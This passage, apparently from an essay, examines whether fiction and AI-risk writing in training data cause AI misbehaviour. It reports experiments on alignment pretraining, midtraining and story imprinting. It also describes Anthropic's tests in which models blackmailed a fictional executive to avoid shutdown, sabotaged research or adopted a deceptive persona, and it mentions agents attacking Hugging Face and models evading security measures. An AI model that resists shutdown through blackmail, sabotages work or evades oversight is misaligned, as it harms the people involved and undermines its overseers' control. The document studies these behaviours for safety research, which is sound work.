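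Readers answered the critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where somebody had reposted the essay. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so demanding to see it first rules out the argument without answering it. Another pointed out that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence could also cause disaster. The second reply is more damaging to the critics' case because it would hold even if they were right that AI systems resemble people.

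The story of Sable is a fair answer to someone who asks how a machine without hands could hurt anybody, because a coherent scenario is enough to answer that question. But the book's title is a claim about probability, and the critics are right that a story can't support it, as Yudkowsky's own essay explains. The critics also use invented cases, such as a colleague whose home-made cookies might be a plot to poison the office, but only to show that the same suspicion could apply to any friendly act.

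Events since then haven't settled the dispute. OpenAI's agents seem to have been pursuing an ordinary task when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack doesn't look like a rare lapse into human vice. But nobody found a plan to kill everyone, and people discovered the attack and could respond, as the critics' account of gradual correction requires.

### Is existential risk itself a fiction?

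Some sociologists make a broader accusation, that talk of existential risk is a fiction that benefits the AI industry. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined things that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers instead of novelists. He argues that artificial general intelligence is the largest such fiction today. Its promises concern a future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can check them, yet they already attract money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue artificial general intelligence.

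On this account, frightening stories help the industry as much as hopeful ones do, because they make the technology sound powerful and its makers sound responsible, and draw attention away from lost jobs, biased systems and energy use. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Sam Altman warned the US Senate about AI while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offered a way to cope with it. Grba makes a similar complaint about academic research on existential risk, which has received money from the technology industry.

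Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested each premise of the claim about distraction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer too. They agree that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They also note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians still act on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for example, signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though some trade-offs are possible.

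Their evidence answers the charge of distraction better than the charge of self-interest, since a company can profit from a fear without drawing attention away from other problems. But a motive is only a reason to check a claim more carefully. Fire alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that artificial general intelligence counts as a fiction because it isn't technically feasible. That is a forecast and needs evidence as much as Altman's forecasts do.

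The same reply works for people who dismiss the risk because it sounds like a film. The forum writer skluug argues that stories about rogue AI are believable for the same reasons that the danger may be real: people may build something more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skluug goes too far in suggesting that people tell these stories because the danger is real, since people also tell stories about vampires. But anyone who rejects the danger has to answer those two reasons, and mentioning *The Terminator* doesn't do that. If someone fears AI only because of that film, pointing this out undermines the fear but doesn't show that AI is safe.

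The 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* showed a comet and an asteroid heading for the Earth, but the fact that these stories were fiction doesn't make objects from space harmless. Astronomers can estimate how often large objects strike by counting craters and tracking orbits. There is no such record for superintelligence, so estimates have to rest on arguments and on the behaviour of weaker machines.

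## Do stories about machines affect the AI systems trained on them?

If stories helped to shape the behaviour of weaker machines, that behaviour is poorer evidence about superintelligence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, which include stories about HAL and Skynet and essays on how AI might turn against people. If a model misbehaves because that text is full of misbehaving machines, we learn something about the text, but less about what a machine would do without that influence.

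### How a model could learn the part

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text. To predict stories well, it has to learn how characters behave, for example that a detective asks questions and a ship's computer reports faults. In post-training, developers then train it on conversations in which an AI assistant gives helpful answers. These conversations can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may act as AIs usually do in its pretraining text. If those AIs usually resist being switched off, a model playing the part of an AI may do so too. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay.

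A small experiment shows how the first step could work. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The model had turned facts about a character into its own behaviour. In a more worrying case, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research during training, probably because the training text included published transcripts of that research.

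Those transcripts weren't fiction. Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the misbehaviour of today's models closely matches what people predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the misbehaviour. To find out, someone has to train several models on text that differs only in its content about AI.

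### Four models and 4,174 questions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

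They then asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 imaginary situations. In one, an AI is designing its successor, and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The bad option is always an action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that would help an AI pursue almost any goal. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't described.

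The table gives the share of bad choices each model made before and after post-training. Every model had the same post-training. The last two columns show the results when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before: covered questions | Before: held-out questions | After: covered questions | After: held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
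| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They also improved answers to the held-out questions, and the benefit persisted after post-training. But the added documents closely resembled the test, and the held-out questions covered the same kinds of danger, so the model may have learned how an AI should answer this sort of question without changing much else. The models barely differed on tests of general personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

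The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the first column suggests. A model that guessed would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time, so 51 per cent doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. On the held-out questions, adding bad examples throughout made no difference. Because each run cost about $35,000, the researchers trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The figures for bad examples added at the end, 74 and 68 per cent, are much more convincing because they are well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

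After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout made fewer bad choices than either the ordinary model or the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early. That fits the last row of the table, where the bad examples came late and the model stayed worse than the ordinary one. It doesn't explain everything, because the first model had already begun to make fewer bad choices before post-training, while it was still being trained on bad examples. The researchers say they don't have a clear explanation.

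### What the filter removed

The fall from 45 to 31 per cent does not isolate the effect of removing science fiction, because the filter removed far more than that. It rejected any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or one of 30 other fictional villains. It also rejected documents that named AI companies, used technical terms such as "large language model", or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, mostly because of such word combinations. The rejected documents included a news report about a public meeting on military AI, illustrated with a picture of a robot that finds land mines.

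Tice and colleagues tried to remove all text about AI from the training data and accepted that they would lose harmless text as well. This suits their question, which is whether discussion of AI affects the systems trained on it. But the result doesn't show how much of the change came from novels and how much from news reports, research papers or essays warning about AI. The documents they added were also a mix of science fiction passages, film plots, and imitation textbooks and lectures.

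*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of fiction. It compares how well two versions of BERT, an early language model, predict missing words. One version was trained with novels and the other without. This measures what novels teach a model about language, not whether they affect misbehaviour. To test that, researchers could train two larger models, one with science fiction and one without, and give both the questions about shutdown and power.

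### The blackmail tests

The best-known AI misbehaviour blamed on science fiction occurred in a test in which Anthropic let AI models read and send a company's email. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down and his emails reveal that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

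The testers invented Kyle, his company and his affair, and gave the models a motive and the means for blackmail. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, which Anthropic says it has never seen.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving Claude to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats in which it could only talk, but the test let it take actions.

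In a related test that gives the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under its own name. Post-training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, so that a different name let the model play another character. This is good evidence that role-playing matters, but it doesn't show where the model learned the other role.

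The researchers then tried to change what Claude expected of AIs in general. They used a model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and weren't about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The effect of such documents also lasted through further training, in which the model learned from rewards.

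Kutasov and colleagues got better results still by training Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like the one in the test had reduced it only to 15 per cent. Claude learned more from reasons than from examples of good conduct alone, and the researchers value stories partly because a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does.

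These experiments all measured the effects of adding text, and none removed science fiction from pretraining to see whether blackmail became rarer. The researchers write that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction, but the experiments didn't test that belief. Anthropic was less cautious in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes its statement that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The belief may be true, but if adding positive stories improves a model's behavior, it doesn't follow that science fiction caused the bad behavior.

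### Where else could Claude have learned it?

Critics of Anthropic's claim point out that people blackmail one another in novels, news reports and court records. Claude could have learned to blackmail from a story about an employee who is about to lose his job and knows a secret about his boss, without reading any stories about machines like HAL.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes such an effect more plausible. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which every character is human. In 100 of them, a helpful person is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the stories contained the behaviour, the model gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations. In one conversation with a rude user, the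 model first gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then told the user to bypass it.

In another experiment, the model learned more from some characters than from others. Helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. The researchers conclude that a chatbot adopts habits more readily from characters who resemble it. If that is also true of novels, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, because he is polite and useful until someone threatens the mission. But the researchers wrote these 500- to 1,000-word stories to teach a single habit, so the stories probably had much more effect than one novel has among billions of pages.

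The plot of the blackmail test could also be responsible. The AI learns about the affair just as it learns that Kyle plans to shut it down, and writers seldom mention an affair unless it will matter. A model that has learned how stories work might continue this one with blackmail whoever the main character was. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, since they think Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story. Testers could check by making the threatened character a human assistant. If the model wrote blackmail just as often, stories about evil AI would explain very little.

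A science fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer rejected the whole approach. In his view, fictional AIs behave badly for the same reason real ones would, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. This is Omohundro's argument, and Claude wrote something similar in one run of the test. It said that decommissioning would end its ability to serve its goal, so it had to prevent this. But Omohundro's argument has been online for years and is probably in the training text, so we can't tell whether Claude worked it out or repeated it. If a more capable machine can work it out for itself, removing every story about Skynet from the training text won't prevent the danger.

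### A convenient excuse?

Some critics also think the explanation is too convenient for Anthropic, because it shifts blame for a product's behaviour from the company to novelists and people who warn about AI, and might pressure them to keep quiet. After Anthropic's announcement, many people online took it to mean that AI is dangerous because people write about dangerous AI.

The company's defenders reply that its researchers needed a theory of what had gone wrong so they could repair the model, and that they never blamed writers or asked anyone to stop. The defenders also argue that the experiments count as evidence, because if a few million tokens of kind stories can change a model's behaviour even after later training, what it learned in pretraining must matter. That is a good argument that pretraining matters in general, but it doesn't show that stories about evil AI in particular were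 the cause, since kind stories might also have counteracted habits the model had learned from human blackmailers.

Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic is responsible for the model's behavior because it chose the text, trained the model and released it. Clarke and Kubrick could not have known in 1968 that anyone would use HAL as training material. If dark stories do make models worse, companies can respond without novelists having to write differently. They can leave the stories out or label them so that the model learns to treat them as bad examples. They can also add better stories, which did far more good than filtering in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

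The case is stronger for leaving descriptions of the security measures used against AI models out of their training data. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that models should not learn from such descriptions. A model without that information would have to work out for itself how to evade the measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. The concern is that a model could use these descriptions as instructions, which applies even if it never imitates a film character.

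### How easily later training undoes the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether a model keeps the motives it learns from documents. They invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens describing AIs that follow a charter of fair rules instead of maximising profit. They then trained it on 8,192 practical examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

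The researchers then repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the practical examples, or 2 per cent, to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so conversation alone would not have revealed the change.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the lesson lasted, but Anthropic's later training supported the good behaviour, while the 164 examples worked against it. Baines and colleagues also found that documents help when later training agrees with them. They conclude that there is too little public evidence to say that this method can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they allow that companies may have better versions of it. Tice and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they trained their four models further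 on bad medical advice, all of them began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, including the one that had started with good examples.

The same weakness could make dark stories less of a threat. Baines and colleagues taught a model to pursue profit, and it chose profit 92 per cent of the time. A similar handful of contrary examples cut this to 46 per cent. A little well-chosen later training might also correct any bad habits a model learns from ordinary fiction, if the developers know which habits to look for.

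### Novels for machines to read

Aaron Silverbook has tried supplying the good examples as fiction. His project, Hyperstition AI, used AI to write 5,000 novels in which the AI characters are kind. The name refers to the idea that a story can help make itself come true. Most of the novels retell existing plots, so Huckleberry Finn now has an AI companion who stays helpful to the end. Silverbook borrowed the plots because AI models are bad at ending stories at the right point. Blog readers also sent in about 200 suggestions, but most didn't have enough of a beginning, middle and end for the AI to follow.

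These novels don't need to be enjoyable to people, unlike the hopeful scripts that the Future of Life Institute commissions. Tice and colleagues tested 5,219 stories of this kind, about 880 million tokens in all, and found that they did much less to prevent bad choices than the short, direct documents about AIs in high-stakes situations.

The next set of stories was about an invented kind of being instead of AI. Turner and a colleague had proposed this being, which has a symbol for a name, loves humanity and keeps to its principles under pressure. Developers could then tell a model that it was one of these beings. Since the symbol would appear nowhere else in the training text, the model would have no bad examples of such beings to imitate. Silverbook didn't really expect this to work, but thought it was worth trying because it needed few resources. His first choice of symbol turned out to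 be popular with an online subculture, so the researchers decided to create a new one.

The result was mildly positive. A model trained on 28,872 of these stories made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model when the researchers told it that it was one of the beings. But its other training text had also been through the filter, which reduced bad choices by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement. The stories, too, had less effect than the direct documents.

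Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction is an inefficient way to teach a model, because much of it describes scenery, plot and other characters. Their models may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a scene in Huckleberry Finn to a question about shutdown. Anthropic got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, less than a fiftieth of the text in the novels. Its models were more capable, and its stories explained the characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.
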